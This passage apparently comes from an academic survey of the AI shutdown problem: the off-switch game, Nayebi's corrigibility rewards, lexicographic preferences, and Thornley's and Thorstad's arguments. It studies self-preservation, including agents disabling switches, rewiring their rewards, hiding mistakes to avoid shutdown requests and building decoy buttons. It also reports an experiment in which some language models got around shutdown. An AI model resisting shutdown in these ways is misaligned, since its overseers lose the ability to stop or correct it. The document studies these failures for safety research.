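Independence can also help keep an agent shutdownable. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximize a human's utility but is uncertain what she wants. The robot is considering an action, and only the human knows how good it is for her. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action exactly when its utility to her is at least 0, the utility of shutdown.

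In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot believes the action is good with some probability and bad otherwise. In our example, it believes the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
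| Defer | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for such a robot than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good, though the advantage is then smaller.

The robot benefits from waiting because the human's choice depends on how good the action is. If the press had a 40 percent chance of happening regardless of how good the action was, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would prefer to act.

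This robot maximizes expected utility and still leaves its switch alone. The First Theorem does not apply because the game is not a shutdown-influencing state. In such a state, manipulation changes the chance of a press but nothing that happens afterwards, whereas disabling the switch in this game changes how much continuing is worth. If the robot defers and the human lets it continue, the action is certain to be good and is worth 10. If the robot disables the switch, it also carries out the action when it is bad, so continuing is worth only 2 on average.

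### Why the robot wants to know

If the human never makes a mistake, the argument doesn't need Independence. Deferring then gives at least as good a result as acting or switching off, whether the action is good or bad, so almost any sensible robot will defer. Independence matters when the human can err, because deferring then sometimes gives a worse result than one of the alternatives. The next table compares an expected-utility maximizer with a risk-weighted agent for which r(x) = x².

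| Robot's choice | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | −2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 6 | 3.6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 30% of the time | 3 | −0.5 |

The expected-utility maximizer defers to the fallible human, while the risk-weighted agent switches itself off without asking her, even though asking carries no penalty. If it asked and she approved, it would go ahead, because the action would then have a risk-weighted value of about 2.1. Before asking, however, it gives more weight to the 12 percent chance that she will approve a bad action, so it chooses not to ask.

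An expected-utility maximizer never has a reason to do this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent can't expect to lose by getting free information before it chooses. For a set of possible answers E and available actions a,

Σ P(E) × maxₐ EU(a given E) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

The agent could always ignore the human's answer, so it changes its action only if the change is an improvement given that answer. Independence ensures that improving the plan for one answer also improves the whole plan. Without Independence, the agent may foresee that it will respond to an answer in a way it now prefers not to. A resolute agent could hear the answer and keep to its original plan, but it would then be ignoring what the human told it.

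Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that real agents may not value learning in the way the off-switch game requires. Many people are sensitive to risk and might want artificial agents to be sensitive to it too. Designers might also want agents that don't assign precise probabilities when evidence is scarce. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer to avoid information.

Neth's other argument applies to expected-utility maximizers as well. Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to new evidence. In general, following this rule exactly is computationally intractable. An advanced agent would also know that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. If there is any chance of such a failure, there is some situation in which the agent should reject free information.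 But we can't infer from this how often such situations arise, and a small chance of a faulty update would matter little when the information is valuable.

### Listening without obeying

Even an agent that always values information may refuse to defer. The action is again worth 10 or −10, and the robot thinks it is more likely to be good than bad. If q is the chance that the action is good and e is the chance that the human errs, deferring is worth 10(q − e) and acting is worth 10(2q − 1). The robot therefore prefers deferring exactly when e is below 1 − q, that is, when it thinks the human is right more often than its own best guess. A robot that is 60 percent confident defers if the human errs less than 40 percent of the time, but at 90 percent confidence it defers only if she errs less than 10 percent of the time.

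In Neth's example, an assistant named Rob is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking it outright has an expected value of 40, and deferring to Alice has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. But Rob might mishear her answer, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

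Rob still satisfies the conditions of Good's theorem. With a 2 percent chance of a misleading answer, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing the answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. Deferring provides information but removes the option of ignoring it. A risk-weighted agent can fail in a different way. If the ±10 action is 90 percent likely to be good and the human errs 20 percent of the time, an expected-utility maximizer would act even after hearing the human refuse. The risk-weighted agent would obey a refusal if it heard one, but it prefers to act without asking, because acting at once is worth 6.2 to it and asking is worth 4.8.

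Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that mistakes by the human weaken the incentive to defer. They consider a human who is more likely to err when little is at stake and a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive to defer is therefore strongest when the robot is uncertain and the human responds well to what is at stake. An autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch.

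Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions are worth proposing. The robot's uncertainty may also shrink as it learns from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might disable its switch, gather information elsewhere and then decide whether to act.

Asking can also carry a penalty, which Good's theorem excludes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) subtracts such a penalty from the value of deferring. A robot that is certain what a rational human wants then does better by choosing the best action itself, however small the penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to robots that know things the human does not. More communication never lowers the expected joint payoff of the human and the robot, but adding a limited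 communication channel can make the robot defer less often.

### When the robot's starting beliefs are wrong

Neth accepts that a robot can reasonably refuse to defer to a human who is probably mistaken, provided the robot's prior, its beliefs before it hears from the human, is sound. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from mistakes in specifying what they want, and specifying a good prior over human preferences may be just as hard. An overconfident robot might, without asking anyone, carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

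Ryan Carey makes a similar objection with a worked example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework that includes the off-switch game. In the example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10 percent chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it value the −50 outcome at 54.

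The faulty robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so nothing the human could tell it about her preferences would make it choose the safe one. It also ignores an order to shut down, because the order gives it no useful information. There is a 5 percent chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is disastrous, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other cases together can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected result is negative whatever the human does. The theorem about deference does not apply here because it assumes the robot interprets the human's choices through a correct model of what she values.

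Carey also considers a robot with a hard-coded override that makes it obey every shutdown command. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected result of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route where the button doesn't work, it will, and the expected result is negative again. Carey recommends a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, which would work despite errors elsewhere in the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and ensuring this is the original shutdown problem.

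*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a condition that does not depend on the agent's reasons for obeying. The agent must shut down when asked, ensure that the human asks whenever letting it continue would do more harm than stopping it, and remain in a state where people can stop it without expecting harm. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with these three properties has an expected value of at least 0 for the human. The proof does not require the agent to maximize utility or have a correct prior, but it does not explain how to build such an agent. They also found no existing algorithm that gave agents an incentive to accept correction in all the simple examples they considered plausible.

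## Continuity: safety goals with absolute priority

An agent that weighs safety against other goals will give up some safety if it can gain enough elsewhere. To prevent this, designers could give safety absolute priority, so that no other gain makes up for a loss of safety. An agent with such preferences violates Continuity but can satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence.

### How lexicographic preferences work

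An agent has lexicographic preferences if it puts its goals in a fixed order and considers a lower goal only when its options are tied on every higher one. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing the second letters only if the first letters match. The earlier agent, which considers facts only when the risk of injury is equal, has such preferences. Suppose it can discover 4 facts safely, or take a gamble that yields 10 facts but causes an injury with probability ε. The agent refuses the gamble for any ε above 0 and takes it if ε is 0.

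No single utility function gives this result. If each fact is worth 1 and an accident −L, the gamble is worth 10(1 − ε) − Lε, which is more than 4 whenever ε is below 6/(10 + L). If L is a million, the agent accepts a risk of almost 6 in a million for the extra facts. A larger L lowers this threshold but never brings it to 0.

Continuity is the axiom that fails. It requires that some mixture of 10 facts and an accident be exactly as good as 4 facts. But the agent prefers the 4 facts if the mixture contains any chance of an accident, and prefers the 10 facts if it contains none. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) use this argument in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* to show that any infinitely bad outcome violates Continuity. They also state Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if a list of utilities represents them, with the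 agent comparing expected utilities entry by entry from the top. If Continuity also holds, one entry is enough.

### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that a single reward cannot make an agent corrigible. He uses the five criteria of Soares and colleagues, which add the building of obedient successors to the conditions of the shutdown problem. His agent can't observe the full state of its environment, so it acts on its beliefs about the state and maximizes the expected discounted sum of its rewards. According to his proposition, no reward function meets all five criteria in every environment with these features:

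- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever
- a rewiring action, which permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant r̄ more than twice as large as any ordinary reward
- catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which earn positive reward.

In the proof, an agent that expects positive reward from continuing doesn't choose shutdown. An agent that can rewire itself does so, because receiving r̄ at every step is worth r̄/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which is more than any ordinary sequence of rewards is worth. Finally, Nayebi adds a state that earns r̄/2 and that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. This gives an agent that can't rewire itself a reason to go through the catastrophe.

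The proposition depends largely on its assumptions. Nayebi fixes the reward for shutdown at 0, although Soares and colleagues were concerned with what value shutdown should have. He also assumes that the agent wants reward itself. An agent that wanted to discover facts would gain nothing from a device that inflated its count of discoveries. Finally, he stipulates that catastrophes earn positive reward. The proposition therefore shows that agents with badly chosen rewards behave badly, but not that the problem comes from having only one reward.

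### Five rewards and their weights

As a remedy, Nayebi divides the reward into five components, ranked by priority. In the basic version, an assistant plays a single round of the off-switch game. The table shows example weights that meet Nayebi's conditions when task utility lies between −10 and 10 and the smallest caution penalty is 1.

| Component | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 43 |
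| Switch access | a penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off-switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Caution | a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well various other goals can be achieved | 21 |
| Task | the ordinary task utility | 1 |

Nayebi calls this combination lexicographic, but his theorems use a weighted sum. Waiting scores at least 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10, even if the assistant lies, incurs the full caution penalty and gets the worst task result. Acting without approval scores at most −43 + 22 + 10 = −11. The assistant therefore always waits, even though it satisfies Continuity and maximizes ordinary expected utility. Since the weighted sum is a single reward, the impossibility result would also apply to it if the game included a rewiring action. The assistant behaves well because waiting earns reward, and a single reward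 function could include that reward from the start.

In any one environment with finitely many plans, a large enough finite weight on safety leads to the same choices as giving safety absolute priority. Suppose any two plans differ by at most D in task value, and any two that differ in safety differ by at least δ. With a weight above D/δ on safety, the agent always chooses the safer plan and uses task value only to break ties. If D is 10 and δ is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, the weight must exceed 10,000. An environment with larger differences in task value or smaller differences in risk requires a larger weight, and no finite weight is enough for all environments. We therefore can't tell from an agent's choices in one such environment whether it violates Continuity.

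For the single-round game, Nayebi proves that the assistant always waits, preserves the off-switch, tells the truth, minimizes side effects and then does its task as well as it can. This holds however poor the human overseer's judgment is, so an autonomous car built this way would wait for a toddler's approval. Nayebi shows that a corrigible assistant can still do harm: if the overseer approves everything, the assistant can carry out an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1. To guarantee that people benefit, he has to assume that shutdown is harmless and that the overseer stops every action expected to be worse than shutdown.

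Nayebi also covers assistants that learn the five components imperfectly. Their chance of failure is at most proportional to their errors in learning and planning. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorem requires it to be small for every possible history. A learned reward that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation, which is where people may most need to stop the assistant.

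### Why the guarantee weakens over several rounds

Over many rounds, rewarding deference can give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose waiting earns 1 per round, acting without approval earns −1, and the agent earns nothing after shutdown. People are about to shut the agent down, but a single unapproved action would prevent this permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, allowing the shutdown is worth 1. Preventing it is worth −1 now and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 later, or 8 in total. The agent would therefore disobey once so that it could keep deferring. Giving deference more weight multiplies both totals and doesn't change the choice, and neither does giving total deference absolute priority.

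Nayebi's theorem for several rounds excludes such cases by requiring that the agent gain more from behaving well now than it could from anything later. He says that weights alone can achieve this only if the discount factor is below 1/3, even in the best case. Otherwise, he says, designers must limit the size of later rewards.

His conditions seem stricter than that. The margin for caution cannot exceed caution's weight, but it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the bound on the total reward per round. Since caution has the smallest of the four safety weights, that bound is more than four times caution's weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that discounts future rewards this heavily would be of little use for long-term work.

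The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds T, because it contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T − 1)

With γ at 0.1 and ten rounds, this is more than a billion, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny. The guarantee that people benefit has an even more demanding condition, which is that the lowest task utility the assistant can expect in any round must be at least the upper bound on task utility.

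The theorem also assumes that every agent the assistant creates inherits the same five components. It therefore doesn't explain why the assistant would build obedient successors, the requirement Soares and colleagues found hardest to meet. Nayebi acknowledges that attackers could overwrite the components. He proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

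### An assistance game with shutdown instructions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses lexicographic preferences in the strict sense. It adds a shutdown instruction to the off-switch game. The human tells the robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot can leave things as they are, block a shutdown, cause one or defer to the human, and each of these choices also includes a way of handling the task. The paper states three desiderata:

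1. If the human says to shut down, the robot never blocks the shutdown.
2. If the human says to stay on, the robot never causes a shutdown.
3. Preferences about the task don't depend on whether the robot shuts down, and preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task.

The third desideratum implies that utility is the sum of one term for shutdown and another for the task. Suppose the task options differ in value by at most 10. For the robot never to block a shutdown, shutting down must be worth over 10 more than staying on. For it never to cause one, staying on must be worth over 10 more than shutting down, which contradicts the first requirement.

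The contradiction disappears if the value of shutdown depends on the instruction, so that the robot gets a bonus for doing what the human says. A bonus of 11 outweighs a gain of 10 from disobeying on one task, but with three such tasks the bonus would have to exceed 30, and no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options infinitely good, so the robot couldn't tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one. The paper therefore gives obedience lexicographic priority over the tasks.

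This doesn't show that safety requires violating Continuity, although the paper's title suggests such a requirement. A finite bonus fails only because the values of the tasks add up without limit. If the robot discounted each successive task by a factor of 0.9, it could never gain more than 100 by disobeying, and a bonus above 100 would be enough for any number of tasks. The robot meets the first two desiderata because its utility depends on the instruction, and Continuity allows that dependence.

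A robot may also fail to learn this dependence from examples of human choices. If the examples leave out the instruction, and people mostly wanted the robot to stay on, the robot learns that staying on is better in general and will block shutdowns. The paper recommends building in the priority of obedience and learning only the task values, but leaves the implementation to future work.

The other two ingredients in the title concern how the robot learns what people want. Uncertainty about this gives it a reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. The paper reports 1,000 simulations in which robots learned a person's utilities from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

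The incomplete preferences in the title are the human's. If she has to choose between options she can't compare, she may answer differently each time. The robot will mistake this for error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. Letting her say that she can't compare the options avoids the problem. This differs from Thornley's use of incompleteness, which concerns the agent's own preferences. The paper's solution to the shutdown problem uses complete preferences.

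### Small risks and near ties

Absolute priority can make an agent useless, because a lower goal matters only when the options are exactly tied on the higher ones. If no two actions carry exactly the same risk of an accident, an agent that puts avoiding accidents first will never consider its other goals. The December 2025 paper gives the example of a robot with an absolute ban on killing, which might refuse to drive to fetch coffee because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. It argues that priority for shutdown instructions is more practical, because the instructions are clear and people can prepare for the consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an airplane's autopilot shuts down.

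Designers could treat small differences in risk as ties, and Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm that allows some slack like this. But ignoring small differences can violate Transitivity. Suppose three plans carry accident risks of 0, 1 and 2 in a million and yield 10, 20 and 30 facts, and the agent ignores differences in risk of up to 1 in a million. It prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because each yields more facts. But it prefers the first plan to the third, because their risks differ by 2 in a million. These preferences form a cycle, which exposes the agent to the classic money pump.

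### Thornley's theorems without Continuity

None of Thornley's three theorems uses Continuity, so violating Continuity isn't enough to escape them. The outcome depends on which goal has priority. Suppose operation yields 10 facts and shutdown yields 4, with the same press probabilities as before. The table compares an agent that puts obeying shutdown instructions first with one that puts avoiding manipulation first. Each pair gives the score for the higher-priority goal, then the expected number of facts.

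| Action | Obedience first | Avoiding manipulation first |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | (1, 9.4) | (−1, 9.4) |
| Leave | (1, 7) | (0, 7) |
| Cause | (1, 4.6) | (−1, 4.6) |

The agent that puts obedience first would shut down if someone pressed the button, whichever action it had taken. The three actions are therefore tied on obedience, and the agent chooses Prevent because it yields the most facts. This problem doesn't arise in the assistance game with shutdown instructions, because the robot there cannot influence which instruction the human gives.

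The agent that puts avoiding manipulation first chooses Leave. It satisfies all the conditions of the First Theorem except Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The Third Theorem doesn't apply to it either, because it violates Pareto Indifference. If two lives contain the same discoveries and end at the same time, it prefers the one without manipulation. The Second Theorem still applies, so the agent will usually have a preference about whether someone presses the button, but it won't manipulate the button to satisfy it.

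In this example, a finite penalty worth more than 2.4 facts would also make the agent choose Leave. But if operation yielded 1,000 facts, the penalty would have to exceed 398. Absolute priority works however much is at stake, which addresses the worry that a trained aversion to manipulation would be too weak. But the aversion could still be too narrow, since the agent would use any form of manipulation that the aversion didn't cover, even to gain a single fact.

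## The assumptions that are not coherence axioms

An agent can refuse to manipulate its shutdown button, however much is at stake, and still satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. These axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but not what it wants. Since trajectories include the agent's own actions, a utility function can rank every trajectory with manipulation below every trajectory without it. The axioms alone therefore do not imply that an agent will interfere with its button, so the shutdown theorems also need assumptions about what the agent wants.

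### A coherent agent that leaves its button alone

Let F(t) be the number of facts the agent discovers in trajectory t, and let m(t) be 1 if the agent ever chooses Prevent or Cause in t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent maximizes the expectation of

u(t) = F(t)/(F(t) + 1) − m(t)

The fraction rises with every fact but never reaches 1. Trajectories with manipulation therefore have negative utility, and all others have a utility of at least 0. Suppose the agent will discover 9 facts, worth 0.9, if it keeps running and 4 facts, worth 0.8, if someone presses the button. The press probabilities are again 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

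| Action | Expected utility without m(t) | Expected utility with m(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| Leave | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cause | 0.81 | −0.19 |

The agent prefers the button to stay unpressed, but it chooses Leave. Without m(t), it would choose Prevent. If it also wanted to discover as few facts as possible, it would choose Cause. Each of these agents maximizes expected utility, so the axioms are compatible with all three actions.

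The function has a flaw, however. Once the agent has manipulated its button, perhaps by mistake, m(t) is 1 whatever it does next, and it has no reason to hold back. Penalizing each act of manipulation separately solves this but creates another problem. The agent might cause its own shutdown now because it expects someone to alter it in a way that would make it manipulate the button twice later. If no life lasts longer than T timesteps, we can avoid both problems with

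u(t) = F(t)/(F(t) + 1) − (2^(T − 1) × m₁ + 2^(T − 2) × m₂ + … + m_T)

where m₁ is 1 if the agent manipulates the button at the first timestep and 0 otherwise, and so on. The penalty at each timestep is larger by 1 than all later penalties combined. The agent therefore never manipulates its button to prevent later manipulation, and past lapses don't weaken its reason to stop.

An agent with a finite penalty for manipulation acts differently from one that gives avoiding manipulation absolute priority when it is unsure whether an action counts as manipulation. To discover 9 facts instead of 4, an agent with the first function would accept a risk of just under 10 percent that it was manipulating the button. Giving m(t) more weight lowers this risk, but no finite weight lowers it to 0.

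### What coherence leaves open

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, pointed out in 2018 that we can fit a utility function over whole histories to any behavior, as with Thornley's redescriptions. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that rewards those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows Shah in concluding that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behavior. The fact-discovering agent is a more useful counterexample than the twitching robot, because its utility function isn't tailored to a single history. In a new environment, it will still look for facts and leave its button alone.

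The philosopher Adam Bales concludes that we can't predict what an AI system will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. We first have to narrow down the utility functions it might have, for example by studying current training methods or by assuming that simple functions are more likely. That requires knowledge about AI systems that the axioms don't provide.

Arguments about shutdown often restrict the agent's preferences by assuming that it cares only about the future state of the world. The online essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* traces much of the difficulty of corrigibility to this assumption. It sketches a paperclip maximizer that scores each plan on whether there will eventually be many paperclips and whether humans will remain in control, and chooses a plan that does well on both. Whether humans remain in control depends on more than the final state, since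 an agent could disempower people now and restore their power later. A plan to build an incorrigible successor would score badly on control, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. But if the agent simply averages the two scores, enough paperclips can make up for some loss of control.

Preferences over whole trajectories can also make an agent manipulate its button. One ranking from the discussion of the essay puts trajectories without a press first, those where the agent shuts down after a press second, and those where it ignores a press last. An agent with these preferences obeys the button but has a reason to stop people from pressing it. A commenter argued that people want their decision to cause the shutdown, which requires more than a press and a shutdown in the same trajectory.

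The function m(t) avoids this problem because Thornley's model labels actions by their effect on the chance of a press. Real actions have no such labels, so an agent that avoids manipulation needs a model of what people would do without its influence. For example, closing a door might keep an operator away from the button or only keep out a draft, depending on what the operator would otherwise have done.

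### Does pressure toward coherence help or hurt?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence arguments may discourage behavior even if they permit it. In the discussion of the post, she distinguishes having goals weakly, as when a system is sometimes drawn toward certain outcomes, from having them strongly, as an expected-utility maximizer does. A system with weak and conflicting goals has a reason to become more consistent, because it would then achieve more of its goals. Shah agrees that this argument makes sense for a system that already cares about something. His claim was only that intelligence alone does not imply caring about anything.

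Bales expects this pressure to be limited. Companies face harsh competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. An adversary who can't exploit an agent's inconsistencies can still lie to it or threaten it, and making an agent fully coherent uses resources that could improve it in other ways. He thinks AI systems may come to resemble expected-utility maximizers more closely, especially in situations they are likely to meet, without becoming fully coherent.

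Even a strong pressure toward coherence would not remove an aversion to manipulation. Suppose an agent gives up 5 facts in one situation to avoid manipulating its button, but manipulates it in another to gain 3. If it reversed both choices, it would still manipulate the button once, but it would discover 2 more facts. It therefore has a reason to trade facts against manipulation at a single rate, but the argument does not determine whether that rate should be 4 facts per manipulation or 4 million. An agent that already applies one rate, like the agent with the function u, has nothing to gain by changing it.

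The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic doubt in the same discussion by comparing expected utility to health points in a video game. One could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor couldn't use them to learn how a healthy liver works. Similarly, we don't know which features of a real AI system would count as its utility function. This makes it harder both to predict shutdown resistance from coherence and to build an agent by writing down a function such as u.

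### Whether engineers can train an aversion to manipulation

The agent with the function u violates only one of the First Theorem's six conditions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. This condition concerns what an agent cares about, and violating it isn't irrational. People often care about how they achieve something as well as what they achieve. Thornley agrees that agents could violate the condition in principle, but he doubts whether engineers could rely on training to produce a suitable aversion to manipulating the button.

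The agent's aversion to interfering with the button may be too narrow. Suppose engineers give an agent less reward whenever it blocks a person's path to the button, until it reliably lets people through. It might have learned not to interfere with the button at all, or only not to block people's path. In the second case, it could still hide behavior that people would dislike, mislead them, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Engineers could train against each of these methods, but the agent might then learn a longer list of forbidden methods instead of a general aversion to interference. Thornley thinks this is a real possibility because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulation. According to his Third Theorem, a patient agent may also be willing to use considerable resources to find a method that is not on the list.

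The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose the agent values each fact equally and treats manipulation as a loss of c facts. It will leave the button alone rather than prevent a press only if

c ≥ (g − f) × (facts if it keeps running − facts if it shuts down)

where g and f are the chances of a press under Leave and Prevent. If manipulation lowers the chance of a press by 0.4 and shutdown never costs the agent more than 100 facts in training, an aversion worth 50 facts is enough. If the agent later finds an opportunity to discover 10,000 more facts by staying on, the aversion would have to be worth 4,000. An agent with the bounded function u would still leave the button alone, but the two agents might have behaved identically throughout training.

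Both worries are about training and how well people can inspect its results. Thornley wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell how general or how strong their aversions were. Better methods for examining trained systems could change this without affecting any theorem. He claims that a trained aversion would not provide real assurance and can be at most part of the solution, but he does not claim that it would fail.

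His own proposal faces the same kind of question, which is whether an agent trained to satisfy POST will keep satisfying it in new situations. Cullen and colleagues tested a Llama model that appeared averse to influencing shutdown, which is weak evidence that an aversion can carry over to new tasks. But their prompts described manipulation openly, so the tests provide no evidence about manipulation that the model would have had to recognize for itself.

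### What changes when someone asks

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out people's ability to tell an agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it and a conditional preference for dropping it when asked. In Thorstad's view, the theorem describes only an agent's unconditional preferences. He extends the shutdown-influencing state so that a human may request shutdown before the agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause. The request can change the choice by changing the agent's beliefs, or because the agent cares about respecting what people want.

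The first assumption concerns the agent's beliefs. Suppose continued operation is worth 10 to the agent if it causes no disaster and −100 if it does, while shutdown is worth 4. The agent initially puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent, so the expected value of operation is 7.8. It thinks people would request shutdown 90 percent of the time if a disaster were coming and 10 percent otherwise. After a request, it puts the chance of a disaster at about 16 percent, and the expected value of operation falls to about −7, so it now prefers to shut down.

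This agent can satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions, including Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The First Theorem therefore still applies, but now implies that the agent will choose Cause. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids this, but Thorstad's allows it. As in the off-switch game, the agent also has a reason to listen, because its prospects are worth about 9.1 if it can hear and act on any request, compared with 7.8 if it never hears one.

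All this depends on the agent trusting the request and sharing people's view of what counts as a disaster. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so the agent does not need to share all human values. But an agent that cares only about discovering facts would have no reason to stop to prevent a disaster that didn't harm its research.

An agent can also care about respecting people's wishes without changing its beliefs. Suppose it treats every attempt to prevent a press after a request as a loss of 20 facts, but is indifferent to such attempts when nobody has made a request. It then prefers a trajectory with a request and Leave to an otherwise identical trajectory with Prevent. This violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem does not apply after a request.

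Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered further problems 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up by researchers at DeepMind, explaining to three models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

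These results support Thorstad's point that an agent may resist shutdown by default but allow it when clearly asked. However, they come from older models in a task where nothing serious was at stake, and they do not show whether a model would try to stop people from making the request.

### Preventing the request

A defender of Thornley can reply that an agent that obeys shutdown requests may still try to prevent them. Suppose an agent expects to discover 10 facts if nobody asks it to shut down, and 4 if someone does, because it will then obey. The chance of a request is 0.5, but the agent could lower it to 0.1 by hiding its mistakes, which would raise the expected number of discoveries from 7 to 9.4. These are the same numbers as in the original shutdown-influencing state, with the request in place of the button press. If the agent satisfies the other conditions and does not care about having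 influenced the request, the reasoning of the First Theorem applies one step earlier.

Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, so he can answer that an agent that cared about human preferences would also care about not preventing them. But such an agent needs a much broader concern than an aversion to disobeying orders. It must also care whether people have the information they need to decide on a request, and Thornley's worry about narrow aversions applies to this concern too. In simple cases, an agent that treats requests as evidence won't try to prevent them, because it wants to hear them, but only if it trusts the people who make them.

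Thorstad thinks Thornley's worries about training rest on an unsupported assumption. He argues that engineers need to train a specific aversion to manipulating the button only if the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who told it to stop. Even if it is difficult to build agents that always do what we want, he thinks it doesn't follow that they will care so little about human preferences. He gives the example of his dog, which won't eat him even though it doesn't always do what he wants.

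This is a fair objection to treating the First Theorem as evidence that AI systems are likely to resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It has less force against Thornley's claim that people lack assurance, because people are most likely to need the button when an agent doesn't care about them. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 agents care about human requests, and that people need to shut down 1 percent of these agents but half of the agents that don't care. Then about a third of the agents that people need to shut down don't care about requests. An agent's usual willingness to obey can therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when people need to stop it.

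### Preferences that depend on the available options

Option Set Independence is the other condition that is not a coherence axiom. The important question for engineers is how an agent behaves when it violates this condition. Armstrong's correcting term violates it by design, and Thornley sees some promise in this approach despite the failures Soares and colleagues found.

The violation itself can be harmless. In the earlier example with two projects, the agent ranks shutdown above the modest project only when the ambitious one is available, and in that case it would not choose the modest project anyway. The disobedient machinery arises instead because the correction cancels any difference in how well shutdown would go.

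Designers can also make an agent's preferences respond to circumstances without violating Option Set Independence. An agent that cares about requests ranks Leave above Prevent after a request and may rank Prevent above Leave otherwise. Its ranking of whole trajectories stays the same, because the request is part of the trajectory. This is harder with Armstrong's agent, which responds to what it could have achieved, because a record of what happened does not by itself include the opportunities the agent passed up.

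## Is corrigibility against the nature of agents, or only of expected-utility maximizers?

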